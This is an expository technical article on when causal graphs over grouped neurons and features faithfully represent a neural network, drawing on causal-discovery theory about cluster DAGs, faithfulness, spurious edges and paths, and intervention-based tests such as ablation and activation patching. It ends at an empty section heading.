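# Causal graphs over groups of neurons and features: when they match the network and when they gain or lose edges

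## Networks as causal models, and two meanings of "faithful"

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network depend on each other and jointly produce an output. Researchers often present their findings as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one part to another means that changing the first can change the second. A large network has too many parts for a legible graph, so they group the parts and draw arrows between the groups. Neuroscientists similarly group neurons into brain regions, and climate scientists group grid points into ocean regions. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2023) works out much of the theory of what grouping preserves, for variables that scientists mostly observe from outside. Researchers can inspect the inside of a neural network directly, which makes some parts of the problem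 easier and others less familiar.

### A network written as equations

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables, called its parents. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. Some values, such as a network's input, come from outside the model. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, most simply with constants.

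*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a logic circuit that has four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄. Gate B₁ outputs 1 when A₁ and A₂ are equal, gate B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and a final gate C outputs 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal. B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0 when the input is 0, 0, 1, 0. If we then hold B₂ at 1, C becomes 1, and A₃ and A₄ no longer affect B₂ or C because the intervention has cut the arrows into B₂.

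A trained feedforward network, one in which activity flows from input to output without loops, fits this definition. Geiger and colleagues write out a small one with thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and an output. The first hidden unit is h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the second is h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Units h₃ and h₄ do the same for x₃ and x₄, and one unit in the next layer is max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Anyone with the weights can read these equations off, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer equations like these from data. The network also has no internal noise. As Asiaee (2026) stresses in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a given input and intervention determine every activation, so chance enters only through the choice of input and intervention.

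A neuron is one of these hidden units, and its activation is its value on a given input. Most experiments on activations use ablation or activation patching. Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces it with its value on a different input. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, only h₁ is active in the first hidden layer, and both h₁ and the second-layer unit above have the value 1. Ablating h₁ to zero lowers the upper unit to 0. Patching in the value that h₁ has on the input 3, 1, 0, 0, which is 2, raises the upper unit to 2.

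Single neurons are awkward variables in large models because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has therefore moved towards features. It defines a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that goes with some concept and influences behaviour related to it. In practice, a feature is usually a direction in that space or an element of a learned dictionary of directions, and researchers treat its strength as one variable. Here, "units" are the neurons or features used as variables before any grouping. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation graph. It consists of units or larger components, and the connections between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour.

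A graph can be too large to read even when every equation in it is known. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) graphed the features that were active on a single prompt. They found on the order of a hundred active features per token (a word or piece of a word), and up to millions of edges for a short prompt. Pruning typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduced the behaviour explained by a fifth, but the pruned graphs often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports thousands of nodes in circuits of this type, also for short prompts. Researchers therefore group features that seem to do the same job. Until recently they did this largely by hand, according to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which automates the step.

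### Reading independence off a graph

A causal graph also implies that certain variables should be unrelated in the data, and three small patterns are enough to work out which.

In a chain X → Y → Z, X influences Z through Y. For example, when a language model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Dallas" feature might activate a "Texas" feature, which activates an "Austin" feature. Across many prompts, "Dallas" and "Austin" are correlated. Among prompts where "Texas" is equally strong, "Dallas" gives no further information about "Austin", provided there is no other route between them.

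In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the middle variable affects the other two. If "Texas" activates both "Austin" and "cowboy", they rise and fall together even though neither affects the other. The association again disappears among prompts with equal "Texas" activity.

A collider, X → Y ← Z, behaves in the opposite way. Let X and Z be independent coin flips, scored 0 or 1, and let Y be their sum. One coin gives no information about the other, but in the cases where the sum is 1, each coin determines the other.

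Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collider already blocks the path, unless one conditions on it or on something downstream of it. A set of variables separates two others when conditioning on the set leaves every path between them blocked. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example with five variables, in which A has arrows to B and C, B and C each have an arrow to D, and D has an arrow to E. Conditioning on A separates B from C, because it blocks the fork at A and the collider at D blocks the other path. Conditioning on E as well opens the path through D, because E is downstream of D, so B and C are no longer separated.

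The Markov property holds when variables that the graph separates are statistically independent. An acyclic causal model always has this property if the influences from outside are independent of one another. That condition fails when the inputs are the words of a sentence, because those words are statistically dependent. Statistical faithfulness is the converse of the Markov property and means that variables that are independent in the data are separated in the graph. It isn't guaranteed, but many methods that infer causal graphs from data assume it because they leave out an arrow when they find that variables are independent. Without faithfulness, variables can be independent even when an arrow connects them.

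### Paths that cancel

Faithfulness fails most simply when two influences cancel. Let X, U and V be independent inputs to a small network, with Y = X + U and Z = Y − X + V. There are two directed paths from X to Z, one through Y with weights 1 and 1, and a direct one with weight −1. Substituting for Y gives Z = U + V, so X and Z are independent although an arrow joins them. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) gives the general form, with noise terms in place of U and V. If the weights are a from X to Y, b from Y to Z and c from X to Z, and X has variance 1, the covariance of X and Z is c + ab, which in this example is −1 + 1 = 0.

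Ablating X would not reveal the arrow, because Z equals U + V whatever value X is set to. To reveal it, one has to hold Y fixed while changing X, and then Z falls by one for every unit added to X.

A single intervention can reveal other cancellations. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) gives a model with Y = 2A − 2U + 4C + noise, in which an association of −2 through U cancels A's effect of 2 on Y. Given C, A and Y are unrelated in the data, but changing A by hand would still move Y by 2 per unit. Interpretability researchers can make such changes, which is a large advantage over most users of causal statistics, though the previous example shows that this advantage has limits.

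When weights are drawn at random, exact cancellation has probability zero, but near-cancellation can still occur, and with finite data it looks the same. Olko and colleagues generated random nonlinear models and tested whether every pair of variables that the graph leaves connected had a correlation above a given threshold. For models with only six variables and about one neighbour per variable, roughly half passed at a threshold of 0.03, and about 20 per cent at 0.1. The proportion fell further as graphs grew larger or denser. Trained networks are vastly larger. Their final weights are also not drawn at random, so even the probability-zero argument does not apply to them without further assumptions. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) notes that the degree to which paths cancel has no clear measure outside linear models, so it is also hard to say how close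 a network comes to cancellation.

### The other faithfulness

Interpretability researchers use "faithful" in a different sense. Ameisen and colleagues build a simplified stand-in for a language model that exactly reproduces the original's activations and outputs on the prompt under study. Because the stand-in could still compute them differently, they perturb both models and compare the effects. They call the degree of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness". Applied to a graph, the term means that the graph correctly predicts what happens in the real network when someone changes parts of the network. This definition does not refer to independence in the data.

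Mechanistic faithfulness always depends on which changes one considers. Asiaee makes this explicit for tests that randomly swap internal variables between two runs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping each with probability 0.5, and the score on one test does not determine the result of the other.

A common test for circuits is weaker than either. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a toy network to show how little this test can establish. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If either node is ablated to zero, the other still produces the right output for both inputs, so a circuit containing only B passes. In that circuit, setting A to 1 has no effect, but in the full network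 it changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever X is 0.

Neither statistical nor mechanistic faithfulness implies the other, as the cancelling network shows. Its true graph, with arrows from X to Y, from Y to Z and from X to Z, predicts every intervention correctly, but it is not statistically faithful because X and Z are independent without being separated in the graph. The collider X → Y ← Z is another possible graph for the same network. Its only separation is between X and Z when one conditions on nothing. If the inputs follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, that is also the only independence in the data, so the collider has the Markov property and is statistically faithful. It is not mechanistically faithful, because it implies that setting Z can move Y, which it cannot, and that X has no influence on Z once Y is fixed, when in fact Z falls by one for each unit increase in X.

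*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes a classic example from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills affect the risk of thrombosis directly, and they also prevent pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel out, pills and thrombosis are unrelated in the data. A wrong graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy then fits the independences, so no independence test on these three variables can detect the mistake.

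In a feedforward network, the order of the layers would rule out that arrow, since Z is computed after Y. Layer order helps less when groups span several layers. It also does not rule out an arrow from an earlier group to a later one that it does not influence at all.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a feature in layer 3 and another in layer 7 correlate only because both depend on an unrecorded feature in layer 1. A graph with an arrow from the layer-3 feature to the layer-7 feature respects the order of the layers and is statistically faithful to the two recorded variables, but changing the layer-3 feature does not affect the layer-7 feature. The arrow is a spurious edge, meaning one with no direct influence behind it. Drawing an edge for a connection whose weight is zero also produces a spurious edge. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) lists these zero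 coefficients and cancellation as the two sources of unfaithfulness in linear models.

A missing edge is a direct influence that the graph leaves out. Correlation misses the arrow from X to Z in the cancelling network. Ablation misses the arrow from A to the output in the toy network with two copies, because B keeps the output unchanged when A is set to zero.

The third error, a spurious path, is a chain of real edges along which no influence passes, so it can occur even when every edge in the graph is correct. Suppose y = max(0, x) and z = max(0, −y). Forcing y to −1 makes z equal to 1, so z depends on y, just as y depends on x. But y is never negative when the network runs normally, so changing x cannot change z. Spurious paths are easier to produce when units are grouped. Suppose a group G contains two unconnected units, g₁ and g₂, where a unit in group A influences g₁ and g₂ influences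 a unit in group B. The obvious way to draw the group graph is to add an edge from one group to another whenever some member of the first has an edge to some member of the second. The resulting graph, called the quotient graph, contains the path A → G → B. Both edges are real, but nothing in A affects B through G.

For any group graph, we need to know which of these three errors it can contain and what would have to be true of the network for it to contain none. An error can enter when someone chains correct edges into a path, when a single number represents all the activations of a group, or when the edges come from statistics or a limited set of interventions instead of from the weights. The graph over single units can also contain errors before any grouping. Causal theory has theorems about several of these steps, but most were proved for variables that each have independent noise and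 a separate mechanism. Networks compute without noise, reuse the same weights in many places and sometimes feed their outputs back in, so each theorem needs checking against the network before anyone relies on it.

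## What an edge between two groups says

Suppose the graph over a feedforward network's single units, its unit graph, is correct. A partition puts each unit in exactly one group. The quotient graph has an arrow from one group to another wherever at least one unit in the first has an arrow to a unit in the second, and it omits arrows inside a group. Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced these graphs into causal inference in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (2023). They call a quotient graph without cycles a cluster DAG, where DAG stands for directed acyclic graph.

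They had in mind people who don't know the unit graph, such as a medical researcher who knows that certain patient characteristics precede a prescription but not how those characteristics affect each other. Interpretability researchers usually already have a unit graph and want to discard detail.

If the unit graph is right, the quotient graph has no spurious edges, because every group arrow comes from a real unit arrow. It has no missing edges either, because every unit arrow between two groups produces a group arrow. Both facts follow from the definition, without assumptions about noise, independence or training.

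A group arrow is nevertheless a weak claim. If A has 100 units and B has 200, there are 20,000 possible unit arrows from A to B, and the group arrow means only that at least one exists. The group arrow is the same whether there is one weak connection or 20,000 strong ones. A missing group arrow is a much stronger claim, because it rules out all 20,000. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) uses this when the group graph is known and the unit graph is not. Its method starts with a graph that connects every unit to every other and deletes the connections that the group graph excludes, which leaves far fewer to test statistically.

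The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the unit graph. Hardly any weight in a trained network is exactly zero, so the exact unit graph contains nearly every arrow that the architecture allows, and so does its quotient. Researchers therefore drop weak connections before grouping the units, which can remove real edges between groups. Suppose each of 100 units in A feeds a unit b with weight 0.01, and a researcher discards weights below 0.05. The pruned graph has no arrow from A to b, yet raising all 100 units by 1 raises the input to b by 1. Summing the weights by group before applying the threshold would keep the arrow, but weights of opposite sign could then cancel.

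### A chain of correct edges with no influence along it

The simplest spurious path between groups is a chain W → Y → Z in which W and Z have one unit each and Y contains two unconnected units, Y₁ and Y₂. W has an arrow to Y₁, and Y₂ has an arrow to Z.

Suppose the network has two inputs, w and x, with Y₁ = max(0, w), Y₂ = max(0, x) and Z = 2Y₂. When w is 1 and x is 3, the units in Y have the values 1 and 3, and Z is 6. Raising w to 5 changes the values in Y to 5 and 3, but Z stays at 6, as it would for any other value of w.

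Testing the two edges separately would not reveal the problem. Changing w changes the activations in Y, and replacing the activations in Y with those from an input with a different positive x changes Z. A researcher who runs both tests and chains the results will wrongly conclude that w affects Z. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change w and look at Z, or trace the path through the unit graph.

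Wahl and colleagues have terms for this difference. Group A is an apparent cause of group B if the quotient graph has a directed path from A to B. It is a true cause if the unit graph has a directed path from some member of A to some member of B. In the example, W is an apparent cause of Z but not a true cause. A single edge always makes its source a true cause, since there is a unit arrow behind it. With two edges, the unit where the first one arrives may not be the unit where the second one starts, and there may be no way to get from one to the other. (Enough connections inside the groups would close the gap, under conditions that also matter for statistical faithfulness.)

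Every true cause is also an apparent cause, because any path through the unit graph also traces a route through the groups. So if the quotient graph has no directed path from A to B, no unit in A influences any unit in B, and a reader can conclude this without seeing the unit graph.

W → Y → Z is still a correct graph. Anand and colleagues prove that, for any acyclic quotient graph, there is a structural causal model over the groups that has exactly this graph and agrees with the unit-level model about every intervention on whole groups. In the example, the value of Y is the pair (Y₁, Y₂). One equation computes the pair from w and x, and another computes Z from the pair, using only Y₂. Combining the equations shows that w does not affect Z, so the error came from using the arrows without the equations.

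Someone who sees only the drawing does not have the equations, and often cannot work out the unit graph either. With one unit in W, two in Y and one in Z, 27 different unit graphs have the quotient W → Y → Z. W can have arrows to Y₁, to Y₂ or to both. Z can likewise receive arrows from either unit or both, and inside Y there can be no arrow, an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂, or the reverse. W influences Z in 23 of these graphs and has no path to Z in the other four. (These are counts and not odds, because training does not pick a graph at random.)

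Anand and colleagues treat a cluster DAG as representing every unit graph compatible with it, so a conclusion follows from the cluster DAG only if it holds in all of them. They prove that if a set of groups separates two others in the cluster DAG under the usual separation rules, it separates them in every compatible unit graph, and that if it doesn't, it also fails to separate them in at least one compatible unit graph. An arrow between two groups therefore means only that one may directly influence the other, while a missing arrow rules this out.

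### Cycles in a network without loops

Let W now contain a feature in layer 1 and another in layer 3, and let Y contain a feature in layer 2. The layer-1 feature activates the layer-2 feature, which activates the layer-3 feature. The quotient graph therefore has an arrow from W to Y and another from Y to W, which looks like a feedback loop even though activity passes through the three features once and never returns to the first. If Y also contains a layer-4 feature that the layer-3 feature activates, the three-step path through the features goes from W to Y, back to W and then to Y again in the quotient graph. A network that feeds its outputs back to itself can have the same quotient graph.

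Arrows in both directions between two groups can come from separate effects that don't form a chain. *Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups* (Parviainen and Kaski, 2017) gives an example with four variables, where v₁ affects v₃ and v₄ affects v₂. If v₁ and v₂ form one group and v₃ and v₄ another, each group has an arrow to the other, but no influence travels further than one step.

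Longer cycles are harder to spot. Anand and colleagues consider the effect of the drug lisinopril on stroke. In their unit graph, the drug affects sleep quality, blood pressure affects comorbidities (other illnesses), and medication history affects whether a patient takes the drug. Suppose a researcher puts sleep quality and blood pressure in one group, and age, comorbidities and medication history in another. The drug then points to the first group, the first group to the second, and the second back to the drug. No two of these nodes point to each other, so checking them in pairs would not reveal the cycle.

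Anand and colleagues allow only partitions whose quotient graph has no cycles, which they call admissible, because the standard tools of causal inference work only on acyclic graphs. A quotient graph with cycles still has exactly the right edges. In a feedforward network, a partition is admissible whenever its groups can be ordered so that each group's last layer is no later than the next group's first layer. A partition that keeps every group inside a single layer meets this condition. Grouping features by meaning often doesn't, because features with similar meanings can appear in several layers.

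Splitting W by layer removes the cycle and gives the accurate chain W₁ → Y → W₃, but adds a node to read. Merging W and Y also removes the cycle, but hides the interaction between them. Wahl and colleagues mention a third option for graphs that allow only one arrow between two groups, which is to draw it in the direction of most of the unit arrows. If ten unit arrows run from W to Y and three run back, this rule draws W → Y and leaves out three real influences, so the graph is missing the edge Y → W.

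Admissible partitions also differ in how much one can infer from them. Anand and colleagues can calculate the drug's effect on stroke from observational data alone if they group age, blood pressure, comorbidities and medication history together and leave sleep quality separate. If they instead group sleep quality with blood pressure, group age with comorbidities, and leave medication history separate, the graph is still acyclic, but they can no longer calculate the effect from observational data alone. This matters less for a neural network, where a researcher can change the activations and measure the effect.

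### Valid conclusions from cyclic group graphs

In *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) allow any partition. They still assume that the unit graph is acyclic, as it is in a feedforward network, and ask what holds in every acyclic unit graph compatible with a given group graph.

At least one such unit graph exists unless the group graph has a cycle that runs only through single-unit groups, in which case the units themselves would form a cycle. Otherwise, we can build one by having one unit in each group of two or more send all the group's outgoing arrows and another receive all its incoming ones. No unit in these groups both receives and sends arrows, so no cycle can pass through these groups.

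The same construction shows that a path between groups does not guarantee a path between their units. If the path passes through a group with two or more units, some compatible unit graph breaks it there. The path cannot break this way at a group with only one unit, because the incoming and outgoing arrows meet at that unit.

One-unit groups can make a cycle in the group graph informative. Suppose A and C have one unit each, B has two, and the group graph is A → B → C → A, so that A appears to cause C. The arrow from C to A joins two single units, so it must also be in the unit graph. If the unit graph is known to be acyclic, it can't also contain a path from A's unit through B to C's unit, because that would complete a cycle. The path must therefore break inside B, and the group graph alone is enough to show that A is not a true cause of C. Yvernes and colleagues illustrate their method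 with a cyclic group graph that has this property.

Their method builds two graphs instead of listing all the compatible unit graphs, since there can be a huge number of them. The first graph contains every unit arrow that could appear in some compatible graph, and the second can be merged with any compatible graph without creating a cycle. To test whether a connection between two groups is possible, they search for it in the first graph, add what they find to the second, and check for cycles. If a cycle appears, no compatible unit graph contains that connection.

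This gives them a version of the do-calculus, three rules that relate the results of interventions to each other and to passive observation. In one of their cyclic examples, P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z), so setting group Z to certain values gives the same distribution of Y as observing those values. The two could differ only if a path led into Z through an arrow from A to B and another from B to Z. The unit where this path enters Z already has an arrow to A, so the path would complete a cycle among the units. In a network with this group graph, recorded activations would be enough to predict the average result of patching all of Z. The graph would also have to show any dependence between the inputs, which cluster DAGs represent with double-headed arrows.

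Each rule applies exactly when the corresponding step is valid in every compatible unit graph. It is still unknown whether combining the rules can produce every valid conclusion, and they cover only interventions on whole groups, not on single units within a group. Yvernes and colleagues prove that cutting every larger group down to three units never changes the answer, so a group of 500 features is no harder to reason about than a group of three. Cutting groups down to two units sometimes does change the answer. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs* (2025) proves that the ordinary separation rules and the ordinary do-calculus work without modification for cyclic group graphs in which each group either has more than one member or is of unknown size.

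### Defining causes by their effects

Apparent and true causes are defined by arrows, whereas Parviainen and Kaski define group causes by the effects of interventions. A group V is a group cause of a group U if setting all the units in V to one combination of values rather than another can change the joint distribution of U. V is a strong group cause of U if V is a group cause of U but U is not a group cause of V. In their four-variable example, each group is a group cause of the other, so neither is a strong group cause.

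Group causes and true causes can differ only when effects cancel. In the earlier network, X's two paths to Z cancel, so if each variable is its own group, X is a true cause of Z but not a group cause. If X and Y instead form a single group, an intervention on that group can change X while holding Y fixed, which reveals an influence that intervening on X alone would miss.

The definition also counts influences that appear only at values the network never produces, such as the negative y in the earlier chain from x to z. A researcher who patches in only activations recorded on real inputs would never see these influences.

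So far, the group graph has come from a known unit graph. If researchers instead infer it from independences between groups, even a single arrow can be wrong. Parviainen and Kaski show this with four groups, S, T, U and V. The independences between the groups fit a graph in which S and T point to U, and U points to V, and the standard rules for orienting arrows would produce this graph. But the data come from a unit graph with the arrows v₁ → u₁ → s₁, v₂ → u₃ → t₂ and s₂ → u₂ ← t₁. Both arrows between U and V run from V to U, so the inferred arrow is backwards. Wahl and colleagues trace the mistake to the assumption that the group graph is acyclic, when the correct quotient graph has arrows in both directions between U and S, and between U and T.

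Parviainen and Kaski also prove that if every group has at least two members, independences between groups can never establish that one group is a strong group cause of another. For any group graph that fits the independences, they construct a unit graph with the same independences in which a second set of units carries influence the opposite way. But in a feedforward network, if all of V lies in earlier layers than all of U, then U cannot influence V, so any group cause from V to U is strong.

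### Single units and whole layers

At one extreme, every unit is its own group, so the quotient graph is the unit graph, and apparent and true causes are the same. But that graph is too large to read, which is the reason for grouping units.

At the other extreme, each layer is a group. In a plain feedforward network, where each layer receives input only from the one before, the graph is a chain from the first layer to the last. If every weight between neighbouring layers is nonzero, every unit has an arrow to every unit in the next layer, so every path along the chain corresponds to a path between individual units. The graph correctly implies that layer 1 can affect layer 5 only through layers 2, 3 and 4. But a trained network and one with random weights have the same graph, so it doesn't show what the network has learned.

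Skip connections make the layer graph even less informative. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have skip connections throughout, so each layer can receive the output of every earlier layer directly. If the units are layer outputs, the quotient graph has an arrow from every layer to every later one. With 32 layers, that makes 496 arrows, compared with 31 in a plain chain. No set of layers separates any two others, and the graph shows only the order of the layers.

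The graph is a chain again if the units are the entries of the running total that the skip connections carry forward, with one group for the total after each layer, because each total determines the next. Both graphs are correct, but they describe different interventions. Fixing the whole running total after layer 5 stops layers 1 to 4 from affecting anything later, but if only what layer 5 adds to the total is fixed, they can still affect later layers.

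Partitions between these extremes can show something about training only where the architecture permits an arrow between two groups but the quotient graph has none. A network with dense weights has almost no such missing arrows until someone prunes the weak connections, so what a group graph shows about training usually depends on how the pruning was done.

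## When statistical faithfulness survives grouping

The separation rules also apply to quotient graphs, where they determine which groups should be independent in recorded activations. The Markov property is used to predict these independences from a known graph, while faithfulness is used to infer a graph from independences found in the activations. Wahl and colleagues asked which of these two properties carries over from units to groups.

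Two groups are independent here if the joint values of all the units in one carry no information about the units in the other. Conditioning on a group means conditioning on every unit in it. The theorems assume that each unit has some noise of its own. Trained networks lack this noise, but we assume for now that it is present, and that the unit graph is acyclic and has both properties.

### What groups inherit

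The Markov property carries over to every partition. If a set of groups separates two others in the quotient graph, those two are independent given the set. To prove this, take any path in the unit graph from a unit in group Y to a unit in group Z. The groups it passes through form a route in the quotient graph, which the separating set must block in one of two ways. First, the route may leave a conditioned group along an outgoing arrow. The unit at the tail of that arrow can't be a collider on the unit path, so conditioning on it blocks that path too. Second, the route may have a collider at some group, with no conditioned group at or below it. The unit path then enters and leaves this group through arrows that both point inwards, so two arrows must meet head to head at some unit inside. That unit is a collider with no conditioned unit at or below it, so it blocks the path.

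It follows that every unit in Y is independent of every unit in Z, but two groups can depend on each other even when no pair of their units does. Wahl and colleagues rule this out by showing that each pair stays independent when one also conditions on any of the other units in Y and Z. Conditioning on these extra units could open a path only at a collider that has one of them downstream. A directed path would then run from the collider to Y or Z, and following it would give an open path between Y and Z in the quotient graph, which is assumed to have none.

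Unexplained dependence inside a group does not break the group graph's Markov property. Suppose Y contains Y₁ and Y₂, only Y₂ has an arrow to Z, and Y₁ and Y₂ are correlated because of an unrecorded variable. The unit graph then lacks the Markov property, but the group graph Y → Z still has it.

Adjacency faithfulness, a weaker form of faithfulness, carries over from the unit graph to the group graph, but full faithfulness does not. Adjacency faithfulness requires only that two variables joined by an edge remain dependent whatever other variables one conditions on. If two groups are independent given some other groups, then every unit in the first is independent of every unit in the second given those groups. Adjacency faithfulness of the unit graph then rules out an arrow between any such pair of units, so there is no arrow between the groups, since a group arrow requires a unit arrow.

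These two results are enough to find the edges of an acyclic quotient graph, though not their directions. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from data, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds the pair independent given some of the others. If it treats each group as one variable and its independence tests are all correct, it keeps exactly the edges of the quotient graph.

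### Edges that only a group reveals

Grouping can restore an edge that tests on single units miss. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* uses the standard example, exclusive or (XOR). Let X and Z be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, except that noise flips the result with probability p below one half. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, so X and Y are independent, and so are Z and Y. The PC algorithm would therefore delete the edges between Y and each of the other two in its first round of tests. But all three variables are 1 with probability p/4, which is 0.025 when p is 0.1, whereas the probability would be 1/8, or 0.125, if Y were independent of the pair. A test of the group {X, Z} against Y therefore finds the edge.

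The logic circuit with four binary inputs described earlier is built entirely from gates of this kind, with 0 and 1 exchanged. If its inputs are fair coins, B₁ is independent of A₁ and of A₂, but not of the pair. Grouping A₁ with A₃ instead would still show no dependence. Intervention reveals the effect of A₁ on B₁ regardless of the grouping, since flipping A₁ always flips B₁.

The group has to be larger when there are more inputs. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) gives an example in which Y indicates, with 90 per cent reliability, whether the number of 1s among three fair coins is odd. Y is independent of each coin and of each pair of coins, so an edge appears only when the group contains all three.

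Small samples can cause similar trouble even when the true distribution is faithful. Lee and colleagues tried to find the inputs of a noisy function that returns 1 when exactly one of three inputs is 1. With 100 samples, a standard method found 28 per cent of the inputs, while a method that looked for dependences involving up to two further variables found them all. With 1,000 samples, both methods found all the inputs.

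Redundancy can also cause tests on single units to miss edges. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example in which a group X affects Y and contains two units, the second a fixed function of the first. A search over single units leaves X and Y unconnected, while a search that treats X as one variable keeps the edge.

### Three ways for full faithfulness to fail

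If the unit graph is faithful, the group graph is faithful too if, whenever two groups are connected in the group graph, some unit in one is connected to some unit in the other in the unit graph under the same conditioning. This condition can fail in at least three ways.

The simplest case where grouping breaks faithfulness is the broken chain described earlier, W → Y → Z, in which nothing connects Y₁ to Y₂. W and Z are independent, and remain so after conditioning on Y. Parviainen and Kaski point out that no acyclic graph over the three groups expresses exactly these independences. A chain or fork through Y would make W and Z dependent before conditioning, and a collider at Y would make them dependent afterwards.

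In the second failure, the units in the middle group are connected. The unit graph is W → Y₁ ← Y₂ ← Z, with Y₁ and Y₂ in one group Y, so the quotient graph is the collider W → Y ← Z. Conditioning on Y should therefore make W and Z dependent. Conditioning on Y₁ opens the path between them because Y₁ is a collider, but also conditioning on Y₂ blocks it because Y₂ is the middle unit in the chain Z → Y₂ → Y₁.

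For instance, let Y₂ = Z + noise and Y₁ = W + Y₂ + noise, where W, Z and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Given Y₁ alone, W and Z have a correlation of −1/3, because for a fixed total, a high W makes a high Z less likely. Given both Y₁ and Y₂, the correlation is zero, because Y₁ − Y₂ is W plus noise and Y₂ is Z plus independent noise.

The third failure can't be detected by checking three neighbouring groups at a time. Suppose the unit graph consists of two separate chains, V → W₁ → Y₁ and W₂ → Y₂ → Z, with W₁ and W₂ in one group and Y₁ and Y₂ in another. The quotient graph is V → W → Y → Z. As in an ordinary chain, V and Y are dependent until one conditions on W, and W and Z are dependent until one conditions on Y. But V and Z aren't connected in the unit graph, so they are independent even though the quotient graph has an open path between them.

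Wahl and colleagues call this a non-local violation. Their own example has the same defining features: every unit path between V and Z is blocked, the only group path is open, and the problem can't be detected from any set of three neighbouring groups. They know of no such violations outside the study of groups. In the two-chain example, the group edges are all correct and the PC algorithm would find them, but someone reading the whole chain could wrongly conclude that V affects Z.

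### Connections inside a group

Wahl and colleagues also prove that a group graph is faithful if its groups are sufficiently connected internally. Their theorem assumes an acyclic unit graph that is Markov and faithful, and has a condition for each way two group edges can meet at a group Y.

In a chain W → Y → Z, every unit in Y that receives an arrow from W must either send an arrow to Z itself or have a directed path inside Y to a unit that does. In a fork W ← Y → Z, for every unit in Y that sends an arrow to one of the outer groups, there must be a unit in Y that sends an arrow to the other. These can be the same unit. If they are different, one must have a directed path to the other inside Y, or a third unit in Y must have such paths to both. In a collider W → Y ← Z, at least one unit in Y must receive arrows from both W and Z.

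The conditions work because they ensure that each open group path has a matching unit path. In a chain, the path can continue from whichever unit it reaches, through the group, to a unit with an arrow to the next group. In a fork, the common source inside Y connects the two sides. In a collider, the path needs to touch only one unit in Y, so conditioning on the whole group opens the path there without closing it elsewhere.

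Each of the three failures breaks one of the conditions. In the broken chain, Y₁ receives an arrow from W but has no path to Y₂. Adding Y₁ → Y₂ would fix this, but adding Y₂ → Y₁ would not, because it would create a collider at Y₁. In the collider example, W reaches Y₁ and Z reaches Y₂, so no unit receives arrows from both. Adding an arrow from Z to Y₁ would fix this. In the two-chain example, Y₁ receives an arrow from W₁ but has no path to Z. Y₂ has an arrow to Z, so W, Y and Z look normal on their own, but Y₂ can't carry any influence from V. The chain condition therefore has to cover every unit that receives an arrow, not just one.

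The 2023 preprint's wording of the collider condition is too weak for longer paths. Suppose the unit graph consists of A → b₁ → y₁ and b₂ → y₂ ← z, with b₁ and b₂ in group B, y₁ and y₂ in group Y, and z alone in group Z. The conditions hold, because b₁ receives an arrow from A and sends one to Y, and y₂ receives arrows from both B and Z. In the quotient graph A → B → Y ← Z, conditioning on Y opens the path between A and Z, but the unit graph has no path between them. One remedy is to require, for a collider W → Y ← Z, a single unit in Y that receives an arrow from every unit in W and Z that sends any arrow to Y. Any path arriving from either side can then reach that unit.

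The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if W is a single unit with arrows to both Y₁ and Y₂, and only Y₂ has an arrow to Z, then Y₁ violates the chain condition. The graph W → Y → Z is still faithful, because W reaches Z through Y₂.

The chain condition also settles when one can trust a path. If it holds wherever two arrows follow one another in the group graph, every apparent cause is a true cause, because any directed path between groups has a directed path between units behind it. This result doesn't use the collider condition, so the counterexample above leaves it intact. (Feedback loops inside groups can provide the necessary connections too, in networks that have them.)

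Wahl and colleagues conclude that groups should consist of units that interact, and that grouping causally unrelated units is risky. In a feedforward network, keeping each group inside one layer guarantees an acyclic quotient graph but goes against this advice, because units in the same layer have no arrows between them. In a chain W → Y → Z with no arrows inside Y, every unit in Y that receives an arrow from W must itself send an arrow to Z. Dense layers meet this requirement easily, but their group graphs contain little information. In a sparse graph of features, a single feature that receives an arrow from W and sends none to Z violates it.

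### How often random graphs fail

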